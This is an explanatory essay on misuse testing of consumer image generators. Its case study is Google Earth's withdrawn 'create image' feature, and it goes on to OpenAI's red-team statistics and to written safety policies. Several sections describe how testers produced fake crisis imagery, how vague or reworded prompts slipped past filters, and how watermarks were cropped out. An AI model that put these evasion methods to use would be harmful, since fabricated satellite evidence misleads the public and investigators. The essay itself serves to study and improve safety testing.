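# Testing consumer generative AI features for misuse before release in services people trust for information

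## The Google Earth case and what pre-release testing is

Misuse testing is any planned attempt to find out, before a product reaches the public, whether and how people could use it to deceive or harm others. It raises special problems when a company adds an image or text generator to a trusted information service, meaning any service people use to find out whether something is true, such as a map, search engine or news app. Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its satellite map of the world, on 30 July 2026 and removed it the next day. The episode was short and reporters followed it closely, so it makes a good case study.

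Google Earth lets anyone with a web browser see almost any place on Earth from above. Its users include open-source investigators, who verify events from public material such as satellite images, maps and videos. Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who does this work, explained the method in a post that jmason.ie's *How to plant a nuclear plant in Iran* (2026) quotes at length. To check a photograph that is said to show a bombed hospital, an investigator finds a picture of the same place that everybody accepts as real and compares the two for differences. Dates matter most, because a dated picture can show when something appeared. Van Ess's example is flight MH17, the airliner that a missile brought down over Ukraine in July 2014. Russia's defence ministry presented satellite images of the area that month. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, compared them with Google Earth's dated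 archive and found that the landscape did not fit the dates the ministry had given.

### The feature and its launch

The new function was a button labelled "create image". It ran on Nano Banana 2, a Google model that can make new pictures or edit existing ones from written instructions. Horowitz (2026), a product manager for Google Earth, announced it in a Google blog post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, and told readers to zoom in to a place, tap the button and type whatever they wanted to see.

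Google's instruction page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, gives the steps in more detail. A user opened a project (a personal map with the user's own pins and notes) in the web version of Google Earth and clicked "create image" in the toolbar. The software captured the current map view as the base picture. The user described a change in a text box and, after a few moments, got the altered scene back, with arrows for switching between before and after. A "refine image" button took further instructions. The user could save the result to the project, where the software attached it to a placemark and stored the camera position so that the user could return to the same angle later.

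The feature differed from an ordinary image generator because it captured the map view. Someone who wants a fake satellite picture from a chatbot has to find a real one first or accept invented terrain, whereas Google Earth users already had the real terrain on the screen. The output kept the light, angle and colours of the genuine scene, according to *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* in Deepfake Watch, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking outlet Boom.

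Horowitz suggested five uses. Teachers could ask for a "hyper-realistic view" of Pompeii in 78 A.D. Curious users could get an infographic about the Statue of Liberty. Architects and planners could show an empty lot in Tokyo as a shopping district in a client pitch, and people planning to build could add a photorealistic lakefront cabin to the plot they had in mind. The last suggestion, for fun, was to show Google's campus in Mountain View as a science-fiction utopia with glass biodomes. The instruction page had more serious examples, including a small solar farm on a hillside.

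A misuse tester could have learned a lot from that list alone. Realism was part of the pitch, at least for Pompeii and the cabin, and adding a solar farm to a hillside is technically the same operation as adding a nuclear plant to a desert.

Deepfake Watch pointed out that Google opened the feature to web users worldwide on the first day, with no waiting list or vetting. Google does seem to have set a quota. According to PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone*, regular users got only a couple of images a day, and anyone who wanted more could pay $75 to $150 a month or sign up for a free trial of Google's cloud service. These limits would slow down a casual prankster but would hardly hinder a propagandist with a budget.

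### What people made with it

Van Ess tried the tool on the evening of the launch. He wrote on X that one typed sentence had put refugees near the Mexican border, and that he had then "planted a nuclear plant in Iran". By the next day the post had more than 2.4 million views, according to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. He also generated images of a fatal crash on a street in Amsterdam and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) quotes his summary that "nothing was refused".

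Newsrooms repeated the experiment almost at once. NPR, the American public broadcaster, generated images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. The news agency AFP produced the longest list of examples, published in The Straits Times as *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026): an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran, a bomb crater in Russia, an Islamic State training ground in Syria, floods across Bangladesh, a migrant caravan at the US-Mexico border and a suspicious warehouse full of vans in the American state of Georgia, which Donald Trump has falsely accused of election fraud. Thomas and Brown reported in *Google withdraws new Earth AI tool after warnings over misinformation risks* that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, generated images of a collapsed Eiffel Tower, a sinkhole under the Great Pyramid of Giza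 and Russian tanks in Kyiv.

The technology site 404 Media reported on the feature early, in *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images*. In tests that FlowingData quotes, its reporter added skyscrapers to a rural area and a homeless encampment to Los Angeles. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* mentions a fake bomb crater in the same city. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks the world's nuclear weapons, made a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and asked readers to tell them apart in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* describes fake images of missile sites in Iran and a cratered American air base, "all for free". The National made an image of the Capitol surrounded by data centres.

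Most of these pictures are fabricated crisis imagery, meaning realistic generated pictures of attacks, disasters, military activity or mass movements of people that did not happen. But the pictures of the encampment, the warehouse and the data centres show nothing violent or even unusual, and would cause harm only in a particular local dispute. A tester working from a list of catastrophes would have missed them.

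The quality of the images varied. When a writer for PC Gamer asked for tanks and troops on a street near home, some of the tanks came out as large as buildings. But the same writer found van Ess's border picture troublingly realistic. Users whose first attempt failed could also try again with the refine button.

Nearly all the known images came from journalists and researchers who were testing the tool and disclosed that the results were fake. None of the coverage describes an image from the feature fooling the public during its day online. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, wrote that users had begun making false images meant for disinformation, but the examples given, a nuclear plant in Iran and refugees near the Mexican border, match van Ess's demonstrations. The closest thing to a report of actual misuse came from GeoConfirmed,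 a volunteer project that verifies images from war zones. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, the group said it was already seeing people use the tool to create military positions and relabel buildings as schools, though it also mentioned people who "experiment". The case is therefore strong evidence that almost anyone could have misused the feature with almost no effort, but much weaker evidence about how much harm would have followed.

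### Google's defence and the rollback

Google initially stood by the feature in a post on X, which NPR dates to Thursday 30 July, the day of the launch. Google wrote that it took misinformation seriously and that every image from the tool contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's own software can detect. It said anyone unsure about a picture could ask Gemini, its chatbot, or use Lens, its visual search tool. It added that it prevented "image creation on harmful topics" and kept updating its protections. The Straits Times noted that the post also linked to a policy that tells users not to engage in misinformation.

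Google's response persuaded few of the people it was meant for. The Federation of American Scientists objected that it left viewers to check the pictures themselves, which in practice they won't do. Testers soon reported that watermark checks failed and that vague prompts got past the filter. Tech Brew could still use the feature to place a nuclear plant in Iran the day after the launch, and found it unclear what Google counted as a harmful topic.

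Google backed down on Friday 31 July. PC Gamer had added the news to its article by 11 a.m. Pacific time, and AFP found that the button was gone. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) includes Google's full statement. Google accepted that people place a special trust in Google Earth to show them the world as it is. The company had seen professionals put the feature to good use, it wrote, but had also seen people sharing screenshots of generated images "that appear to violate our policies", so it was rolling the feature back while it worked on "stronger guardrails". In the feature's defence, Google added that the generated images had never appeared in the main map for others to see and were "watermarked as AI generated".

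The first of those points has some merit. Google kept the generated images out of the map itself, which a careless design might not have done, so anyone who opened Google Earth on 31 July and navigated to Iran would not have found van Ess's nuclear plant there. But the critics worried mostly about images being shared outside Google Earth, and keeping them out of the map doesn't prevent that.

Google's statement also did not specify which images broke which rule or what the stronger guardrails would block, as Schenck observed. Deepfake Watch took the statement as a promise to do the same thing again, but better. That seems fair, since Google described the problem as one of users' conduct and missing safeguards and left open whether Google Earth was the right place for an image generator.

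Nothing in the public record shows that the feature has returned. On 7 August, Hong reported that Google had not immediately answered when asked whether the feature would return. The Google Earth release notes (Google, 2026) list nine updates between the start of August and the end of November, including weather forecasts and a keyboard command menu, but do not mention the return of "create image". This is weak evidence that the feature is still unavailable, because the notes also omit its launch in July.

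### Two facts in dispute

Reports differ on whether the images had a visible watermark. Google states on its instruction page that all generated images had both a visible and an invisible watermark. Tech Brew agrees and adds that the visible one was easy to crop out. But Hong reports that the feature used only digital watermarks, so people would not notice at a glance that a picture was artificial. Google's phrase "watermarked as AI generated" fits either account. It seems more likely that there was a visible watermark, because Tech Brew tried the tool while it was live and describes the mark, whereas Hong wrote a week after the removal, in a passage that builds on a computer scientist's remark that SynthID is invisible to the naked eye.

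The other dispute is over whether users could export the images. Google states that the images stayed inside Google Earth projects and that users could not download them directly or share them outside those projects. Thomas and Brown report that users could download the images and share them on other platforms. BBC Verify may have saved them through the browser, which can keep a copy of most things it displays, or the instruction page may not have matched the product.

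A screenshot gets around both protections, so for misuse it hardly matters who is right. Anyone can take one in a second, on any device, and leave the corner with the mark out of the frame. Google said it made the rollback because people were sharing screenshots. A launch team that relied on "no exporting" as a safeguard would not have prevented this.

### What nobody outside Google knows

On the day of the launch, Evan Hill, a visual forensics investigator at the Washington Post, wrote in an X post quoted by NPR that he was "very curious how or if this idea was red teamed internally". Google has not published what misuse testing, if any, the feature had. Its launch post, instruction page and two statements contain nothing on the subject, so nobody outside the company can tell whether testing failed or never took place.

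Several explanations fit the facts. Google may have tested Nano Banana 2 as a model and assumed that the results would hold in Google Earth. It may have tested the feature itself, but only for the usual forbidden content, such as gore and nudity, and not for an ordinary-looking building in the wrong country. Testers may have found what van Ess found but failed to get the launch delayed. Or someone may have judged that the feature's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, was small. That judgement would have had some basis, because forgers had already made fake satellite pictures from Google Earth imagery during the war with Iran earlier in 2026.

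These explanations call for different remedies. More testing would help with the first two. If the third is true, the testing was fine, but Google lacked an effective release gate, the decision point at which test results can stop or delay a launch. The rollback statement offers a small clue. If the images appeared to violate Google's policies, then the policies already covered them in some form, and the fault lay somewhere between the written rule and the software meant to apply it.

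### Safety stacks, red teams and the difference between misuse and error

A generator in a public product normally comes with a safety stack, which is a set of checks on the request, any input image and the output. Suppose a user has a hospital on the screen and types an instruction to add a bomb crater beside it. One layer checks the words, either against a list of terms or with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden. Another layer can examine the input image. On a map, that layer could in principle use the coordinates to identify the building as a hospital in Gaza. The generator itself may refuse if its makers have trained it to. If it produces a picture, another layer can inspect the result before the user sees it.

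The generated image then gets a provenance mark, which can be a visible label, an invisible watermark or an attached record showing that the image was made with AI. The mark doesn't prevent misuse, and it helps only when someone who doubts a picture looks for the mark and finds it. Google has disclosed which marks "create image" applied and claims to block harmful topics, but it has not disclosed which layers did the blocking.

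The checks can fail by letting forbidden pictures through or by blocking legitimate requests. Suppose 1,000 requests would produce forbidden pictures without the checks, and the checks stop 950 of them. Their recall, the share of forbidden outputs they catch, is then 95 per cent, and 50 forbidden pictures still reach users. Google could tighten the checks to catch more, but it would then also block more people with good reasons for asking, which is called over-refusal. For example, a teacher might want NPR's picture of the flooded Capitol for a lesson on sea levels, while a forger could type the same words to get it for a false news report.

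Van Ess's "nothing was refused" is a striking result, but it does not measure recall. To measure recall, a tester needs a written rule for which pictures are forbidden and enough requests to make the percentage reliable. Outsiders did not have the rule, and with a couple of free images a day they had little chance to send hundreds of requests.

Red teaming is misuse testing in which people or programs act as an adversary. The name comes from military exercises, where a red team stands in for the enemy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. In practice, a red teamer picks something the policy forbids and tries to make the system produce it. If a plain request fails, the tester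 rewords it, splits it into innocent steps, or starts from a harmless picture and gradually refines it. Requests written to get around the policy are called adversarial prompts. Van Ess needed only plain sentences, so a red team that had spent one afternoon trying plain sentences about war zones would have found the problem.

Misuse testing takes other forms too. A team can run a fixed set of forbidden requests through every new version and compare the scores. Before anyone types a prompt, it can also list who might want to abuse the feature and why.

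Companies draw their red teamers from several places. Employees know the system and can test it early, but may share the product team's idea of the typical user. Contractors bring specialist knowledge, such as of weapons or elections. Other AI models can write and send thousands of adversarial prompts overnight, far more than people could, but these tend to be variations on ideas someone has already had. Companies can also involve people who deal with the consequences of misuse. In *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, anlen and Gregory (2026) argue that proper consultation with media and civil society groups would have identified the misuses of "create image" before launch. Both work at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, so they are recommending groups like their own. They are probably still right, because Van Ess found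 misuses in one evening without inside knowledge.

Misuse testing can happen at several stages. The team that builds a model usually tests it before passing it to product teams, who may put it into a chatbot, a photo editor and a map within the same year. A product team can test again once the whole feature works, including its buttons, base images and sharing rules. The results then go to the release gate, if there is one. After launch, the company can continue testing by watching what real users do. For "create image", the only misuse testing the public can see happened after launch, and unpaid people outside Google did it.

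All of this concerns misuse, the deliberate use of a feature to deceive or harm. A feature's own errors are a separate problem. In January 2025, for example, Apple paused the AI summaries that its iPhones made of news alerts because some of them were false. One, under the BBC's name, was a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The software had garbled a real alert without anyone trying to trick it.

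A company can test for errors by sampling ordinary use and counting how often the output is wrong, and a low enough rate may be acceptable. This method doesn't work for misuse, because an adversary keeps trying until something works and then uses it again. A failure that appears in one request out of ten thousand may be the only one that matters. Better output can also make misuse more harmful. Apple's summaries were dangerous because the software did its job badly, but the image model did its job well when it produced the nuclear plant in Iran. A better model would have produced fewer absurd tanks, but its fakes would have been more convincing.

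Accidental errors and deliberate misuse are easy to confuse. The National found a line near Google Earth's prompt box reminding users that generative AI can make mistakes and that they should double-check it. That is sensible advice for the teacher with the Pompeii picture, but it doesn't protect against a forger, who already knows the picture is false. The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* compares the rollback to Google's decision in 2024 to pause Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures of people, and describes both as part of one pattern. Both launches may have been hasty, but the Gemini pictures were errors, and tests for such errors would have shown Google little about whether someone could use the Earth tool to fake bomb craters.

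People disagree about what should have happened before 30 July. Some would test the model and its filters against a written policy, while others would test the whole feature in the setting where people will use it. Many product teams trust staged release more, opening a feature to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. Some doubt that image generators belong at all in services people use to check facts, however well they perform in tests. Others want lawmakers to require pre-release testing instead of leaving it to each company's choice.

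## Testing the model and its filters against a written policy

AI companies use the same method for much of the misuse testing they publish. They write down what a model must not produce and collect adversarial prompts for each forbidden category. They then run the prompts, count the forbidden outputs that get past the safeguards, and repeat the test for the next version. OpenAI reports such results for its image generators in documents it calls system cards.

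Companies like the method because a written rule and a fixed set of prompts, which van Ess did not have, make the results repeatable. A second tester can run the same prompts and get roughly the same number. An engineer who adjusts a filter can find out the next day whether the change helped. Users can read the rules, and an outsider who thinks one is missing can complain. Whoever decides whether to release the feature gets a figure, which is harder to dismiss than a red teamer's unease.

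The method also takes little work to repeat, because once the prompts exist, software can send them and another model can grade the results. OpenAI released three versions of its image generator in under seven months of 2026, and human testers starting from scratch each time would have struggled to keep up.

### How OpenAI tested Images 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published on 21 April 2026, gives enough detail to follow one of these tests from start to finish. The safety stack had two layers. In the prompt layer, classifiers checked the request before image generation began. In the image layer, a "safety reasoning model", which can process both text and images, checked everything that went into the generator, and then the finished image before the user saw it.

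OpenAI assembled 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images across all the categories it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. It collected a picture for each prompt, had a separate AI grader judge each picture against the policy ten times, and used the consensus. By that standard, 685 of the pictures, or 22 per cent, were forbidden. OpenAI then checked whether either layer would have caught each of the 685.

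The image layer caught 598 of the forbidden pictures and the prompt layer caught 529. Both layers caught 469, only the image layer caught another 129, and only the prompt layer caught another 60. Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1 per cent, and missed 27. The breakdown shows an engineer how much each layer adds. Without the prompt layer, 87 forbidden pictures would have got through instead of 27.

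OpenAI also gives a more flattering figure, that 99.1 per cent of the prompts (3,085 out of 3,112) led to a "safe output". This combines 658 forbidden pictures that the layers caught with 2,427 pictures that the grader did not flag. The second group makes up more than three-quarters of the total, so the result depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. If the grader misses a forbidden picture, that picture counts as a success. OpenAI acknowledges in its later card that automated labels may contain errors, but it does not discuss whether the grader and the image layer make the same ones. Both are AI models applying OpenAI's policy, so they may well miss the same pictures. In that case, the pictures most likely to get past the filter are also the most likely to be missing from the count of forbidden pictures.

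### Why thinking mode had lower recall

OpenAI also ran the same prompts in Images 2.0's "thinking mode", in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. The first run produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI repeated the prompts until it had 6,944 images.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
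| Of these, caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, caught by either layer (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The share of all prompts that ended in a forbidden picture on the user's screen was almost the same with and without thinking mode. That share is the rate at which the model makes forbidden pictures multiplied by the rate at which the filters miss them. The filters had lower recall in thinking mode, missing one forbidden picture in eight, against about one in 25 without it. That is about three times the miss rate, but the model made forbidden pictures less than a third as often in thinking mode, so the two differences nearly cancelled out.

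OpenAI attributes the lower rate of forbidden pictures to its training. In thinking mode, the model has learned to turn an adversarial request into a safe one, so someone who asks for a gory battlefield might get a battlefield without the gore. OpenAI does not explain the fall in recall. The requests that the model tones down are probably the blatant ones, which the filters also catch easily, leaving a smaller set of borderline pictures and innocent-sounding prompts that are harder to catch. The prompt layer's results fit this explanation, since its catch rate fell furthest, from 77 to 48 per cent, as one would expect if most of the remaining requests looked harmless.

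So recall alone is a bad way to compare two systems. A company could raise its recall by making the model worse, because a model that draws every blatant request produces many images that the filters can easily catch.

The two modes give nearly identical results after filtering, but if the filters fail completely, standard mode gives a forbidden picture for 22 per cent of these prompts and thinking mode for 6.7 per cent. For a team adding a generator to a map, the figure before filtering may matter as much as the figure after it, because the team may not borrow all of the model's filters or may need to change them. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation that covers two other image generators, describes a similar contrast. Nano Banana Pro, a sister model of the one in Google Earth, tended to rewrite a harmful prompt silently and draw something milder. Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company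 ByteDance, relied more on blocking, and when a request got past the filters the picture was often highly toxic.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, reports the same kind of test for the next version's two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI ran both on a set of adversarial prompts, along with the older Images 2.0 for comparison. Sunburst ended up showing a forbidden image for 1.09 per cent of the prompts, Flare for 1.41 per cent and Images 2.0 for 1.64 per cent.

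Yet in April the figure for Images 2.0 had been 0.87 per cent in standard mode and 0.84 per cent in thinking mode. The old model's reported leak rate had almost doubled over the summer.

OpenAI does not explain the difference. The September prompts may have been harder or included more from the categories where the filters are weakest. The grader or its policy may have become stricter. The method of counting also changed. In April, OpenAI graded the pictures first and then asked whether each layer would have caught them, while in September it sorted the prompts by their final outcome. OpenAI may also have altered the safeguards around the old model between the tests. A change in the test seems the most likely cause, and OpenAI cautions that the September findings apply to a "fixed adversarial test set" and to the specific models and safeguards it evaluated.

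The September card shows a fall from 1.64 to 1.09 per cent between two models tested on the same prompts, which makes the new model a third better. Someone who instead compared the April card's 0.87 per cent with the September card's 1.09 per cent would wrongly conclude that the new model was a quarter worse, because the two cards used different prompts. The absolute percentages depend at least as much on the prompts as on the models.

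Even "a third better" claims too much, because none of the differences in forbidden images shown to the user was statistically significant at the usual threshold, either overall or in any category. OpenAI checked the differences with McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts. It uses only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes, and measures whether those prompts split more unevenly than chance would explain. There was a significant increase in the share of prompts that the models turned into safe pictures by themselves, from 75.2 per cent for Images 2.0 to 77.0 per cent for Sunburst and 79.4 per cent for Flare, so the filters had less to block. This is good evidence that the models improved, but there is not yet good evidence that users of the whole system were any safer.

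The results by category also show that the overall average depends on how many prompts of each kind the test includes. For Sunburst, the share of prompts that ended in a forbidden image ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86 per cent for what OpenAI calls "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing"; for hate it was 0.36 per cent. A test made up only of wrongdoing prompts would therefore have given the same model a failure rate about eight times as high as a test made up only of hate prompts.

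Some of the categories were also small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts behind its percentages, but the extremism results are consistent with 39 prompts, on which Images 2.0 failed once and the new models never failed. The political results (0.35, 0.71 and 1.06 per cent) are consistent with one, two and three failures in 282 prompts, so one more failure could change the ranking.

Results on a public benchmark look very different from those in either card. On T2ISafety, a standard test for image generators, *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52 per cent and Seedream 4.5 a rate of 40 per cent. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. These rates can't be compared directly with the 99 per cent for OpenAI's generator, because the models, prompts and graders were all different, so they don't show that OpenAI's generator is about twice as safe as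 Google's. To compare its own generator with a rival's, a launch team has to run both on the same set of prompts.

Changing the test prompts makes results from different rounds less comparable. If a company never changed its prompts, its results could be compared directly over time, but its engineers would gradually fix the failures on that particular list, and the scores would improve faster than the product. New prompts avoid this problem, and rerunning the old model on them restores the comparison, as OpenAI sensibly did in September.

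OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next version, which can make animated GIFs, on 4 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. Anyone comparing the card's figures with September's should first check whether OpenAI ran the older models on the same prompts. GIFs also give testers more to check, since animating a harmless still can make it show an event that never happened, such as smoke rising from a real building.

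According to the announcement, people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If one request in a million resembles the prompts in the September test, that is 4,000 requests a week, and at Sunburst's rate about 44 forbidden pictures would reach users. If the proportion is one in a thousand, the weekly total is nearly 44,000. A policy test cannot show which proportion is closer to the truth, and OpenAI stresses that its prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. The percentage measures how the system handles an attack, and estimating the number of attackers requires other data.

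### What the written policies leave out

The main objection to this method is that it finds only what the policy forbids. The grader compares each picture with the rules and counts it as safe if it breaks none. If OpenAI's prompts had included a request for a bomb crater beside a real hospital, and the policy had contained no rule against it, a flawless forgery would have been counted with the 2,427 acceptable pictures in the April card and raised the safety score.

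Google's published documents suggest that something of this sort could have happened with the model in Google Earth. Google's technical name for Nano Banana 2 is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a short public description known as a model card, appeared in February, five months before the launch of "create image". Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, writes there that its safety policies aim to prevent harmful content, "including" six kinds:

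- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for harmful activities
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

The list, which Google DeepMind describes as its standard framework, does not include fabricated events. It does include medical advice, which few people seek from an image generator, so it looks like a list written for chatbots and then applied to an image model.

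Google DeepMind tested the model for safety. Its model card lists automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming by specialist teams "across the policies", checks by evaluators from outside the development team, and ethics and safety reviews before release. But the card gives no results from these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how many forbidden images got through, how often the model would refuse to alter a scene, or whether anyone tested it with fake disasters. The card does give results for quality. People compared pictures from rival models side by side, and Google DeepMind converted their choices into ratings like those used in chess. At editing objects and environments, the skill van Ess used to put a nuclear plant in Iran, the new model scored 1,018 against 945 for the original Nano Banana.

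Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which set out what the company's chatbot should avoid producing, address the problem much more directly. Their section on harmful factual inaccuracies includes incorrect information that endangers people's physical safety, such as "erroneous disaster alerts or inaccurate news about ongoing violence". A fake satellite picture of a burning oil terminal, passed around during a war, would seem to fit this description. So people at Google had considered false reports of disasters and attacks when they wrote the policy.

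However, the guidelines seem to be aimed more at a chatbot's mistakes than at a user's lies. The rule covers inaccurate outputs, and a picture is not obviously inaccurate when the user asked for exactly that picture. The inaccuracy comes later, when someone adds a false caption. The guidelines also forbid gratuitous violence, real or fictional, but that rule is about gore, and an aerial view of a crater contains none. The guidelines are also for the Gemini app, and nothing Google has published shows whether it applied them, or an equivalent, to Google Earth.

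The third document, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), puts the duty on the user. It bans "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities" in the Google products that refer to it. Its examples include scams, impersonation, misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, and passing off generated content as the work of a human. The policy bans most of these only when they are done "in order to deceive". Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

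This rule is close to useless as a standard for testing, because a filter or grader can't determine from a picture of a flooded Capitol whether someone made it to deceive. It is reasonable as a rule for people, and would clearly cover a propagandist who published a fake crater as news. It may also explain why Google's rollback statement oddly said that pictures the tool had freely produced "appear to violate our policies". If Google meant this policy, the tool could have worked as designed while its users broke the rules.

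OpenAI's categories are broader but have a similar gap. The September card reports results for sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse and wrongdoing. A ninth group, "other", covers religious figures and satire, fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, attempts to get around the safeguards, and image-based requests. In the same card, OpenAI warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sensitive "imagery of real people, places or events", and states that such images break its usage policies. The results mention fabricated depictions of real people, but not of places or events. OpenAI may have tested those under "political" or "other", but outsiders can't tell, and a company considering adding this generator to a map would have no figure for the misuse that concerns it most.

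### Can the companies simply add a category?

Defenders of policy testing can reasonably answer that none of these lists is presented as complete. Google DeepMind introduces its six kinds of harm with "including", and the Gemini guidelines use "such as" throughout. Google also states in the guidelines that users can engage with the chatbot in limitless ways and that it will update the rules as it learns. Google DeepMind adds that its evaluations align with the Prohibited Use Policy, so the testing may have covered that policy's ban on misinformation. If the test left out fabricated crisis imagery, somebody should write the rule, collect the prompts and run them, but the method needs no other change.

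OpenAI did this for another danger before releasing Images 2.0. It tested whether the model could draw something like an infographic that would help a novice make a biological toxin, a risk already known from text models. A bioweapons expert examined the results and found that a few were accurate enough to be of possible use. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, used a monitor to apply it to everything entering and leaving the generator, and built a set of 772 pictures to check that the monitor caught them. Google could have taken the sentence about disaster alerts in its chatbot guidelines and asked how the same risk might appear in a picture.

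Test prompts can also come from outside a list of categories. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, a recent language model, with its predecessor on difficult requests drawn from real use and human red teaming, including cases where the context was dangerous but no single request was openly harmful. In its image cards, OpenAI describes a move from matching outputs to a taxonomy to judging whether they could do real harm. The Images 2.5 safety stack also examines an input image and the instruction together to spot malicious edits. A map generator needs this kind of check because a satellite view of a hospital and the instruction "add a bomb crater" are each unremarkable until someone combines them.

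These are real improvements, and they show that policy testing is less rigid than its critics suppose. But the word "including" only makes the policy open-ended, so that a company can say afterwards that a picture was forbidden all along. The test set is still a finite list of prompts that somebody wrote or collected, and it will have none about fabricated events if nobody thought to include them. A new feature also has no requests from real use before launch, though its maker can borrow some from similar products.

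The missing rule for Google Earth would also have been hard to write. A ban on inaccurate pictures of real places would have ruled out everything the feature made, including the photorealistic cabin by the lake and the solar farm on the hillside, neither of which existed. Google would have had to decide which false pictures were harmful on a map and describe them precisely enough for a grader to apply the rule consistently. Explosions and tanks are fairly easy cases, but the warehouse in Georgia and the homeless encampment in Los Angeles are not, because neither would look out of place in an architect's presentation. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block much of what Google built the feature for.

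The team that trained the model also could not have written a rule against realistic fires next to buildings for every product that might use it. Such a fire is an ordinary request in a film-maker's image editor, where a general ban would be absurd. But when the same request is applied to a real refinery in a country at war, on a satellite map that journalists rely on, it produces apparent evidence of an attack that never happened.

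## Testing the whole feature where people will use it

The same request can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so some researchers argue that a single safety check on the model can't cover every product. They want the product team to test again inside the map, search page or news app, with the real buttons, the real base images and people who resemble the real audience.

### What the model never sees

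The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that a model can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own. The main example in their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, is the phishing email, a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as many legitimate office emails do. The harm is in the file, which the model never receives, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

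In Google Earth, the picture lacked a caption such as "Gaza, this morning", which a propagandist would add only when posting it elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't be used to determine whether the subject consented. They still thought it reasonable for a company to refuse all nudes, because that would be a far smaller loss than refusing all emails.

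Likewise, a ban on bomb craters in a satellite map would inconvenience only a few people, such as teachers and emergency planners. The map team can accept that because it knows what the map is for, while the team that trained the model also has to serve film-makers. The fake warehouse in Georgia is more like the email, because nobody could ban it without inconveniencing many more people.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the sweeping title of Narayanan and Kapoor's piece and argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing models is useful.

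More seriously, their argument also applies to products. Google Earth has no access to the caption either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that red teaming can't settle whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes, and that most defences belong where attackers use the output, such as on social networks. This supports product testing less than its advocates might like. Still, a product team knows much more of the context than a model team does, including the coordinates, the genuine picture underneath, the ways of saving and sharing, and what users expect to see. It can find out how easy a particular abuse is and how convincing the result would be, even if it can't prove that nobody will try.

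### Three layers of testing

Google's own AI laboratory published a scheme for this kind of testing nearly three years before the launch of "create image". Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide the work into three layers. The capability layer covers what the system can produce, the human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use it or see its output, and the systemic layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

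They use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, a tester can measure whether the output is accurate, but accuracy alone isn't enough, because a fictional video of a cat scuba diving is inaccurate and deceives nobody. So they add measures of credibility and relevance to current events. At the human interaction layer, the tester shows the output to people and checks whether they believe it and whether it changes their views. At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media, but only after many people have used the system for some time.

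In May 2023, an AI-generated picture led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. A test of the image model alone would have recorded only a picture of smoke near a building. The damage came from editors and traders acting on the picture, so testing also needs to cover how people respond to what a feature produces.

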